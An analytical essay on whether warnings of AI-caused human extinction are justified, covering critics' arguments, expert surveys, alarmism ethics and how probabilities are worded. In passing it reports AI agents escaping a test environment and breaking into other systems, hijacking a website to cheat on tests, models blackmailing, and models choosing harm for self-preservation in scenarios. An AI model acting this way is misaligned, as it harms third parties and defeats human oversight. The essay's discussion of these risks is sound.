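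Of those who make this charge, Marcus (2026) concedes the most in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He says that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. He defends Coxon against people who spread lies about his career, and thinks Coxon is well placed to report what his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, though not to judge whether they are right about the wider world. Marcus argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted power, they would still have to kill every human being, and he has never seen a convincing explanation of how they would do it.

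"Imaginary" can mean that the catastrophe has never happened, that nobody has said how it would happen, or that no observation could show that the prediction is wrong.

### It has never happened

People who warn about extinction agree that today's AI can't cause it. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that there was no such risk "right now", because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He said the worst they could do was perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also wrote that current models are not an extinction threat, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

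An observation supports one theory over another only if it was more likely under that theory. Coxon and his critics all expected humanity to be alive in October 2026, so its survival to that date doesn't favour either side. The absence of disaster would be stronger evidence if the dangerous conditions had already arisen many times. Someone who predicts that the next airliner to land will crash contradicts a record of millions of safe landings, but no such record exists for superintelligence.

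This defence works only until the conditions are met. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that in some of the most aggressive scenarios, which he thinks the world is heading towards, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If people are still firmly in control then, that will count against him, but only mildly, because he said "could".

### Nobody has said how it would happen

The usual account of how people might lose control of AI explains why a system with the wrong goal would resist correction. It is much less clear about how everyone would then die, and Marcus attacks this step. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares' book the best attempt so far, but finds it unconvincing on this point.

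One possible reply is that people can often predict who will win without predicting how. A beginner can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to name the winning moves, so it is unreasonable to demand a superintelligence's detailed plan. But chess players start with equal pieces, and even a grandmaster cannot win with only a king. In a conflict with a superintelligence, people would start with the armies, the factories and the power stations.

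Marcus pictures the struggle as a war and complains that people who predict extinction know nothing about how wars work. In Yudkowsky and Soares' account, AI kills everyone as a side effect of pursuing something else, which does not require a war. This has precedents, since people have driven many species extinct without fighting them. Humans would be harder to eliminate than the dodo, because they live on every continent and would notice what was happening.

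The case for losing control therefore has fewer gaps than the case for extinction. If, for illustration, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI and one such loss in five would kill everyone, the chance of extinction by this route is 2 percent. Someone who believes these figures and warns of a 10 percent chance of extinction has left out a step and overstated the danger fivefold.

### No observation could refute it

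Critics have told the founders of Mechanize, an AI company, that their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the founders reply that this prediction is closer to theology than to science (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They focus on Yudkowsky and Soares' book because they think it comes closest to a standard statement of the critics' case.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an AI trained by anything like today's methods will develop preferences very unlike ours. They compare training to evolution. Nobody who knew only how natural selection works could have predicted that humans would enjoy ice cream, and they think it is just as hard to predict from an AI's training what it will want once it has more power.

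Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the weaker systems that already exist, not to see a murderous superintelligence. If it predicts nothing about them, they say, it is unfalsifiable in practice. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares' book argues that friendly behaviour reveals little about what a system wants, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues respond that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be plotting to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence.

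The cookie comparison leaves out the AI's training. People trust the coworker partly because they know a lot about humans who bake, and because nobody kept adjusting the coworker's brain until the coworker started baking. If a system would give a polite answer 99 percent of the time whether its underlying motives were good or bad, a million polite answers would not help us tell which motives it had. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore reasonably treat politeness as weak evidence of good motives.

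But they also list cases of bad behaviour, which they say a theory of "alien drives" predicts. These include blackmail by one of Anthropic's models, cheating on coding tasks by another, and several models that, in a hypothetical scenario, chose to kill a human to preserve themselves. If these cases support the theory, good behaviour in the same tests must count against it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of tests if it has alien drives and in 1 percent if it doesn't. One failure multiplies the odds of alien drives by five. Each pass multiplies them by 95/99, so 39 passes cancel one failure. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so a million conversations with one model should count as something closer to one test than to a million.

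The idea of alien drives could be proved wrong if its defenders gave such figures in advance, but they have not given any. That is a better criticism than calling the idea unfalsifiable. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict how easy it would be to make language models friendly, and afterwards maintained that their theory had allowed for it all along.

Barnett and colleagues also think that all the behaviours on the list are human rather than alien. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, called this a red herring, since a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. This is a good reply, because a blackmailer with superhuman abilities is frightening whether or not its motives are familiar. But the comparison with humans also makes catastrophe less certain, because humans vary and some could be trusted with power.

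Another reader objected that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because dangerous behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, and critics dismiss experiments that do produce it as artificial. Logic can identify a danger before anyone observes it, as when an engineer calculates that a planned bridge would collapse, but that calculation relies on tested laws of mechanics. Yudkowsky and Soares' comparison with evolution has no such laws behind it, and Barnett and colleagues think the comparison is a poor one. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains AI models, adjusts every parameter directly, so Barnett and colleagues think it is more like learning in a human brain than like evolution. Through that kind of learning, a child who grows up where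 everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Direct adjustment does not always produce the intended goal either. The agent that ignored the moved coin, for example, had learned the wrong goal even though training shaped its whole network. The experiment shows that such errors happen, but not that they are inevitable or that engineers would miss them in a more important system.

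Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Barnett and colleagues about whether engineers would find faults in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think people get one try, because methods that worked on a weak AI must work immediately on one strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period between those two stages, when AI would be like Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the world. During that period, they argue, engineers can find and fix faults, as they did with cars and planes. This would fail if a system behaved well during training as a strategy, because its faults would stay hidden until it was stronger. People can observe how long the middle period lasts and whether faults show up during it.

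### What AI agents did in 2026

LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a testing environment. It also summarises a Reuters investigation, which found that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a communally edited German website earlier in the year and used it as a base for cheating in tests and other rogue behaviour. Coxon said the agents had hacked into other people's infrastructure "entirely of their own accord". These incidents match some steps in the feared mechanism but not others.

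| Step in the feared mechanism | Observed by early October 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI pursues a goal by means that nobody authorised | Yes, on other organisations' systems |
| AI gets out of an environment meant to contain it | Yes, in the July break-in |
| AI harms people to preserve itself | In hypothetical scenarios that researchers devised |
| AI improves itself until it is superintelligent | No |
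| AI permanently defeats human efforts to stop it | No |
| AI kills everyone | No |

After the July break-in, nobody can reasonably call the first two steps imaginary. But it does little to settle the argument between Barnett and colleagues and the people they criticise. Barnett and colleagues had already named reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, as one of the most plausible future risks. Hijacking a website to cheat in a test looks like reward hacking by a more capable system. It is also what Yudkowsky and Soares would expect from a system whose goals differ from its makers'.

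The break-in is more informative about whether people can make AI safe by fixing one fault after another. Barnett and colleagues had cited OpenAI's models as evidence that this works, saying that each one from GPT-1 to GPT-5 was easier to control than the last. As Barnett and colleagues would expect, people noticed the break-in and could learn from it. But it happened at OpenAI, after years of such fixes. If incidents like this become rarer as agents grow more capable, that will support their view. Agents that hid their aims, or kept resisting after a test ended, would be much stronger evidence against it than the break-in is.

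### Exaggerating for a good cause

It can be wrong to frighten people even about a real danger. Pearson (2026) treats "alarmism" and "fearmongering" as synonyms in *Democratic Alarmism*. An alarmist leader might say that a virus kills 5 percent of patients while believing that it kills 1 percent, or that an approaching army is nearer than it is. Describing the worst case without saying how likely the milder ones are can also be alarmist. A leader might also invent a threat, by provoking a military crisis to spread fear or by preaching about hell without believing in it.

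Pearson mostly compares what leaders say with what they believe or what the available information indicates. By that standard, someone who says there is a 10 percent risk is an alarmist if they believe it is 1 percent, but not if they believe it is 10 percent on reasonable evidence, whether or not the catastrophe happens. In everyday use, "alarmist" also covers people who sincerely overstate a danger.

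Some philosophers defend exaggeration when the motive is good. Martha Nussbaum allows a politician to call a hurricane a "monster storm" if people would otherwise fail to evacuate. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that accurate figures often leave people too afraid of plane crashes and not afraid enough of bad diets. An AI campaigner could similarly argue that a 5 percent risk sounds abstract, and say 20 percent instead.

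Pearson answers that deceiving people and making them fear for their lives takes decisions away from them, so exaggeration is democratic only if the public consents. People can't agree to a particular deception and still be deceived by it. Pearson therefore proposes that a representative group of citizens hear from experts and decide when leaders may exaggerate and by how much, and that voters hold those leaders to account afterwards. No such group has allowed anyone to exaggerate the risk from AI, and the public cannot vote out a campaigner or a researcher, so good intentions do not justify the campaigner's 20 percent.

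### When fear needs a justification

Honest warnings frighten people too. Harbin (2020) points out in *Inducing Fear* that serious fear is a form of suffering. It can also distort people's beliefs by making them pay too much attention to risks and expect fewer good outcomes. Deliberately causing it therefore needs a justification, just as preventing illness justifies the pain of a vaccination. Coxon's post had over 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), so even a little fear per reader would add up to a lot.

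Harbin's examples come from private life. A father does wrong if he plays on his daughter's doubts about her boyfriend to keep her close. An older sibling who frightens a teenager away from hard drugs may not be doing wrong, because the fear can serve the teenager's own interests. Fear has value only for what it leads people to do, so if a friend takes proper care over COVID-19 without being afraid, Harbin thinks nobody can insist that the friend feel fear too.

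Harbin distinguishes fear that makes it clearer what to do from fear that leaves people unsure how to go on. A warning about AI that doesn't include a request is likely to produce the second kind, as Forlini found when her friend asked what to do. This is a reason to ask people for something, such as support for an inquiry or a particular law, although they may also want to know about a danger they can't do anything about.

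Harbin holds that whether it is acceptable to frighten someone for their own good depends partly on how things turn out for them. People who warn about AI can't know the outcome when they speak, so it is fairer to judge them by what they could reasonably expect. Otherwise we would have to blame every forecaster who warned of a hurricane that then veered out to sea. Emerick adds in *Oppressive Fear* that people are often responsible for their emotions as well as their actions, and sometimes ought to let go of a fear and avoid adding to other people's. This applies to people who repeat a warning as well as to the person who first gave it.

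### Hans Jonas and the duty to fear

The German philosopher Hans Jonas thought people sometimes have a duty to make themselves afraid. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that technology had given people the power to ruin life for future generations, but that they feared for themselves and their families and hardly at all for strangers in the distant future. He wanted them to imagine what might happen to those strangers vividly enough to be moved by it. Jonas was thinking mainly of pollution and exhausted resources, which he considered a greater threat than nuclear war.

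If Jonas is right, the fact that a harm exists only in the imagination is not a good reason to reject a warning about it. The same is true of every future harm, and people who refuse to imagine one will feel no need to prevent it.

But people cannot feel emotions on command, so it is odd to say that anyone ought to feel one. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, discusses three familiar things people might mean by it: that fear fits the facts, that it would be useful, or that a good person would feel it. Greta Thunberg seemed to demand something more when she told her audience at Davos in 2019, "I want you to panic." Ferguson interprets such demands as calls for an effort of imagination, which people can choose to make. They picture the danger, notice how they feel about it and reconsider whether that feeling is adequate. He cites Aristotle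 in support, who described fear as pain at the appearance of a coming evil and thought that people could, at least sometimes, call up such images at will.

On this interpretation, someone could do as Jonas asks and still conclude that there is little to fear. Ferguson gives the example of a child who is afraid of monsters, which would be the right response only if there were a monster in the bedroom. Similarly, a superintelligence about to kill everyone would deserve fear, but imagining it more vividly does not make it more likely to exist. Jonas accepted that people do not always fear most what most deserves fear, and he called fear a useful "first word" rather than the last.

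Vivid imagination also has a drawback, since Sunstein's work shows that people greatly overestimate how likely a worst case is when it is shocking enough. Ferguson notes that demands for fear also pressure people to feel what the rest of their group feels. Shared feeling may help a movement act together, but it isn't evidence about the danger. Someone who follows Jonas's advice about AI therefore also needs an estimate of the probability from another source.

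### Two warnings from September 2026

Hubinger's public reply to Coxon does well by these standards. He gave a likelihood of more than 10 percent within the next decade, presented the figure as his own, and ruled out the most frightening misreading, that existing chatbots might kill everyone. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. He does not seem to have said more than he believed, so Pearson's definition of alarmism does not cover him. He also has a reason of the kind Harbin accepts, because the danger threatens the people he was warning. The main weakness of his reply is that he suggested nothing for them to do. Whether people should be as afraid as his figure implies depends on whether the figure is sound, and his sincerity cannot establish that.

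The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* exaggerates how near the danger is, which is one of the forms of exaggeration that Pearson lists. It opens with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030. Coxon had said "by the end of the decade", and Samuel Marks, another of the three, had said that some developers feared extinction within the next few years. But Hubinger's estimate covers the period to 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 percent risk over that period would mean only about 4 percent by the end of 2030, and less if the danger grows as AI improves. The article quotes his figure and his decade correctly a few sentences later. The mistake may have been careless rather than deliberate, but it gave readers who stopped at the opening more to fear than Hubinger had, without helping them.

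## How confident experts are, and how they should say so

Evan Hubinger is one researcher at one company, so his estimate of more than 10 percent could be unusual. The research group AI Impacts, for which Katja Grace surveys AI researchers, has asked thousands of others for their estimates. It published its latest results in September 2026, the same month as Hubinger's post, but collected the answers in December 2024, before any of today's leading AI systems existed.

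Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the sample for a survey by AI Impacts. The group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the group analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents estimated how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent because a minority gave much higher figures.

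According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each person gets one of three versions of the question at random. One version covers only disasters that result from people's inability to control AI, and another covers only the next 100 years. Across all three versions in the 2024 survey, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

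The median had doubled from 5 percent in 2023, but opinion may have moved less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half say 10 or above. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that between 38 and 51 percent already gave answers that high in 2023, depending on the question.

AI Impacts admits that it can't tell how much of each answer to its survey refers to literal extinction, and that some people wrote in to say they had other outcomes in mind. The survey therefore doesn't show that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone. Hubinger's claim is stronger than the typical researcher's because he was talking about the death of all humans within ten years, while the plain version of the survey question includes disempowerment and sets no date.

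### Why only 3 percent named extinction

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3 percent named existential risk, a figure that *Nature* reported in April 2026. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), the team offers it as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative dangers receive.

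| | Survey by AI Impacts | Survey by University College London |
|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | December 2024 | June and July 2024 |
| Invitations | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Replies analysed | 1,580 (8%) | 4,260 (4%) |
| Question | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | What one thing most worries you? |
| Main result | 51% said at least 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |

Both sets of researchers may have answered truthfully. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance may worry more about fraud, because it is already happening and she may know how to reduce it. The AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers think this way. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of respondents to that survey said the spread of false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, but only 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals. Differences between the two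 samples can't explain that gap, because it appears within one of them.

The 3 percent figure also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. They read 3,718 answers and assigned each to one or more of about 50 categories. "Alignment and control" (4 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) were separate categories, though one "disempowerment" answer was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which AI Impacts' question explicitly covers. Adding these two categories and those for advanced AI and unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12 percent. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6 percent of answers.

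Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says the 3 percent figure isn't the full story, since a larger group worried about controlling future AI. But her article is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, and the survey cannot show that, because a question about people's greatest worry doesn't measure their other worries. The survey does refute the claim that most AI researchers fear extinction above all else. Others claim that hardly any researchers take extinction seriously, which the AI Impacts survey refutes.

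Another London result is harder to reconcile with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87 percent of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. If the two surveys describe the same population, at least 38 percent of researchers hold that view while giving at least a 10 percent chance to something like extinction. Some of them may have been thinking of today's AI when they weighed benefits against risks, and others may expect enormous benefits. It is also possible that they don't mean their probability estimates literally.

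### Do researchers mean what they say?

One experiment suggests that some people's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked. AI Impacts describes a 2023 study in which researchers showed people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who were asked the ordinary question.

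Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is tiny but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many people in her survey also gave figures far above 10 percent, which are hard to interpret as attempts to express one in a million. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the experiment. These are good reasons to think that most researchers who say 10 percent do not mean a minuscule risk, but weaker reasons to think they mean 10 percent rather than 3.

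The survey's answers about timing depended heavily on wording. The researchers surveyed gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio says the team that ran the survey doesn't know why the gap is so large. The answers about extinction varied less, with medians of 5 or 10 percent in 2023 depending on the version of the question, but those versions were also more alike.

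About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply, and they may have been less worried than those who did. But even if researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to answer the survey, they would still make up 34 percent of everyone invited, compared with 51 percent of those who replied.

AI Impacts tried to keep this bias small. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it offered people $50 to take part. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent. This is strong evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result. It also shows that people reach 5 percent without much thought, so agreement among many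 of them is weaker evidence than if each had studied the question.

Critics object to the question as well as the sample. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly complain that asking researchers for predictions treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. Both complaints are fair about the median answer of 10 percent, which doesn't show anyone's reasons. But the survey also reports how widely the answers vary, which is a measure of the field's uncertainty.

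The figures are much higher in self-selected groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of AI Impacts' question to the audience of an event at Harvard, whose median answer before it began was between 40 and 60 percent. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the largest AI laboratories. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that it found these people through its own contacts and that too many of them come from safety teams, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. AI Impacts' sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds respondents. Nobody has surveyed a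 representative sample of the people who build the most advanced systems.

### Putting a number on a gut feeling

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters can check this every week, but nobody can check it for forecasts of human extinction. This is the strongest reason for calling the risk unquantifiable, and it fits Hinton's description of such estimates as gut feelings.

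The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Someone who accurately predicts the next year deserves some trust about the next thirty, but less, because the skill may not carry over. The article's best answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows. Its second-best answer is that AI probably won't, but that the odds remain disturbingly high.

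Well-known people give such different estimates partly because they are estimating different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 46 percent for Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training language models on human feedback. His post *My views on "doom"* (2023) gives that figure as the probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in the same period at 20 percent, so quoting 46 percent as his estimate of extinction more than doubles it.

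Grace replies to people who reject all such numbers that governments can't avoid guessing. "Policy decisions are big bets on guesses about the future, implicitly," she writes. A government that lets companies build whatever they like is betting that the risk is small or that intervention would be worse, and refusing to state a probability only makes that bet harder to examine.

This does not require anyone to name a single figure. A sceptic about precise estimates could say that the risk lies between 1 and 30 percent. By the break-even calculation, that range would justify a research programme that was worth its cost at any risk above 0.1 percent. It would not settle whether to halt AI development if a halt was worthwhile only above 5 percent, because 5 lies inside the range. The AI Impacts survey shows a similar pattern. Portfolio reports that 72 percent of the researchers wanted more work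 on AI safety, but they split almost evenly on the pace of development, with 34 percent preferring faster progress, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent slower progress.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, liked some of the questions in the 2023 survey but told Scientific American that it should have focused on careful risk analysis rather than on how much people should worry. Grace would partly agree, since she calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that more dedicated analysis is often a better response to them than acting on the exact numbers.

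### How much evidence a warning needs

Even people who agree on the evidence can disagree about whether it is strong enough to say that AI is dangerous. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

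The same reasoning gives a threshold for warning people. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the harm that a false alarm does, and M the harm of failing to mention a real danger. Speaking up has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and silence has an expected cost of pM. The two are equal when

p = F / (F + M).

If a false alarm and silence about a real danger are equally bad, someone should warn only when the danger is more likely than not. If silence is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, to 1 percent. A researcher who thinks that AI warnings lead to terrible laws will consider a false alarm very harmful and demand strong evidence, while one who thinks that a warning might help prevent extinction will consider silence very harmful and demand much less.

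Several AI companies reasoned this way in 2025, when they added safeguards while still unsure whether their models would help novices make weapons. Wrongly concluding that the models would not help would have done much more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. This suits AI warnings well, because a listener who hears "I think the chance is 10 percent" can judge for themselves how bad the harm would be. "AI is dangerous" combines that judgement with an estimate of the odds, and a listener who disagrees about the harm can't separate the two.

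But Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 10 percent must accept the hypothesis that 10 percent is the right figure, and the evidence for that hypothesis is never complete either. Heather Douglas found that scientists face such choices much earlier, when they interpret their data. Her paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses laboratory studies of dioxin in which pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting an ambiguous slide as a tumour risks needless regulation, while ignoring it risks harm to public health. Someone judging whether an AI agent's odd behaviour in a test was a malfunction or an escape attempt faces the same kind of choice.

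Douglas also argues, in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), that values may influence how much evidence a person demands but may not take the place of evidence. The prospect of extinction is a good reason to warn people at a 5 percent probability instead of waiting for 50, but someone who calls extinction likely because it would be so terrible is treating a value as evidence.

### "Possible", "10 percent", "likely" and "certain"

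People who warn about AI choose among words that commit them to very different things.

| Wording | What the speaker claims | What would count against it | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction is "possible" | The chance is above zero | A proof that it can't happen | Finding out how likely it is |
| The chance is "10 percent" | One in ten, on the speaker's evidence | Evidence against a step in the argument, or a bad record on other forecasts | Measures worth taking at a 10 percent risk |
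| It is "likely" | More likely than not | Safeguards that keep working as AI becomes more capable | Much costlier measures, if they would reduce the risk |
| It is "certain" | People have no realistic way to survive | One credible way in which they could | Nearly anything that would prevent it |

Experts who say only that a disaster is "possible" are the least likely to be proved wrong, but they tell the public very little, and those who call it "certain" are the easiest to refute. Suppose people build a superintelligence and survive. A sceptic who had put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent would have given survival a 99.9 percent chance, and someone who had said 10 percent would have given it 90 percent, so the result would hardly distinguish between them. It would count heavily against someone who had said 99 percent, because that person had given survival only a 1 percent chance.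 Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, warnings of a 10 percent risk should prove unnecessary nine times out of ten, and it is fair to remind the public of that when giving one. Stating the likelihood also reduces the blame a warner gets when nothing happens.

Many warnings are conditional. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses near-certainty about what a superintelligence would do, but does not predict that anyone will build one. In recent statements quoted by Axios, Christiano expects permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without better alignment, and adds that in that case "most people could die". He expects the first outcome and calls the second possible. A headline that said he expected most people to die would omit both the condition and the "could".

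A single word can also make an expert's estimate sound lower than it is. According to the summary at the top of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), researchers see more than a 10 percent chance that AI "could" wipe out humanity, but Hubinger estimated the chance that it will. The chance that AI becomes able to wipe out humanity must be at least as high, and is probably higher, because a system with the ability might never use it. The body of the article reports his estimate as a chance of extinction.

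### How readers understand probability words

When experts express a probability only in words, readers supply their own numbers. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for intelligence estimates, discovered this in 1951, after his staff had written that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65 percent chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

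AI researchers now use similarly vague phrases. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A reader could take that to mean 2 percent or 40 percent. Polls that offer only verbal answers have the same problem. In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AI that improves itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found this very plausible and 33.3 percent somewhat plausible. Readers can't tell from these answers whether the researchers are more or less worried than the people AI Impacts surveyed, since a person may find a 5 percent risk very plausible.

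The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tried to solve the problem by defining its terms. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu, with Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, asked participants to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and give the probabilities they thought were intended. Participants' answers were too close to 50 percent: they took "very likely" to mean much less than 90 percent and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10, and many did so even with the panel's definitions in front of them. Budescu and other colleagues found the same tendency in a 2014 study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries.

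Vague words about AI risk can therefore mislead in both directions. A scientist who puts the risk of extinction at 3 percent and calls it "very unlikely" may leave readers more frightened than she is, while one who puts it at 95 percent and calls it "very likely" may leave them less frightened. Budescu and his colleagues found that it helps to print the numerical range beside the word every time. "Very unlikely (less than 10 percent)" takes little more space and leaves readers less to guess.

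The climate panel also rates its confidence in a finding separately from how likely the event is. An AI researcher could likewise say that he puts the risk at 10 percent but has low confidence in that figure because it rests on an untested argument. The public would then know how readily he would change his estimate, which they could not learn from Hubinger's number alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes another approach to loss of control. It says fairly firmly that AI systems at the time of writing could not cause it, a claim that tests can check, but for future systems it reports the disagreement among experts instead of giving its own estimate. Some of those experts call the danger "likely enough to matter", which is a judgement of inductive risk more than a probability, because even a 1 percent chance of a large enough disaster matters. Since the report has to represent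 experts from many countries, describing their disagreement is more honest than averaging their views. A legislator choosing between measures would still want to know how many experts hold each view and what probabilities they have in mind.

### Blunt and hedged speech

Nate Soares thinks that too many people who fear AI are embarrassed to say so. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges them to state plainly what they believe, including those who work on policy and think they must sound moderate. One of his reasons is that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They find it easier to take extinction seriously when the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious problem than when the speaker mentions it apologetically, which teaches them that it is shameful to believe.

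In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. This suggests that hedging is common, but it is one man's account of other people's conversations, and outsiders can't verify it. If it is accurate, the public has been hearing lower estimates of the risk than the speakers hold, which misleads people just as exaggeration does.

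The objection to bluntness is that it rewards people for sounding surer than the evidence allows. A flat statement that AI will kill everyone is memorable and easy to repeat, but a listener who hears nothing else won't learn that researchers who have considered the same arguments put the probability anywhere from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

Soares asks people to say what they believe, and a person who believes in a 10 percent risk can do so without claiming certainty. "I think there is a one in ten chance that this kills my children, and I want it stopped" is as blunt as any protest slogan. The hedge "one in ten" tells the listener how likely the speaker thinks the harm is. Soares is right to want people to drop phrases such as "important long-term considerations", which only protect the speaker. His advice can't correct overconfidence, though. Soares is close to certain about what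 a superintelligence would do, so when he speaks plainly the public hears near-certainty, and people still dispute whether his argument justifies it.

People with moderate estimates have a further reason to take his advice. If they speak vaguely while people at the extremes speak clearly, the public will conclude that experts believe either in certain doom or in no danger, although the AI Impacts survey suggests that a large share of researchers believe neither. Two people in the Palisade interviews avoid such vagueness. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that an absurdly high number. When the interview turned to whether such warnings are marketing, his colleague Mary Phuong told viewers that they should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

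## What people gain and lose by warning

In psychological experiments, ordinary people, local politicians and AI researchers all expected to get into trouble if they warned of an unlikely disaster. This is evidence against the claim by many critics that people warn about AI because they gain from it. When Mary Phuong tells viewers to be suspicious of her, she assumes only that her job might affect what she says.

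### Why people keep quiet about unlikely dangers

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In the first, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risks who saw a 5 percent chance of a deadly new virus within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. The virus would kill millions if it came and there was no vaccine. If the country bought the vaccine and the virus never came, the money would be wasted.

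If an expert warns that a deadly virus has a 5 percent chance of appearing, a $10 billion vaccine is a bargain. Even if the virus would kill only one million people, the vaccine would save 50,000 lives on average, at $200,000 per life. But 19 times out of 20 no virus appears, and people remember that the expert's warning cost them $10 billion.

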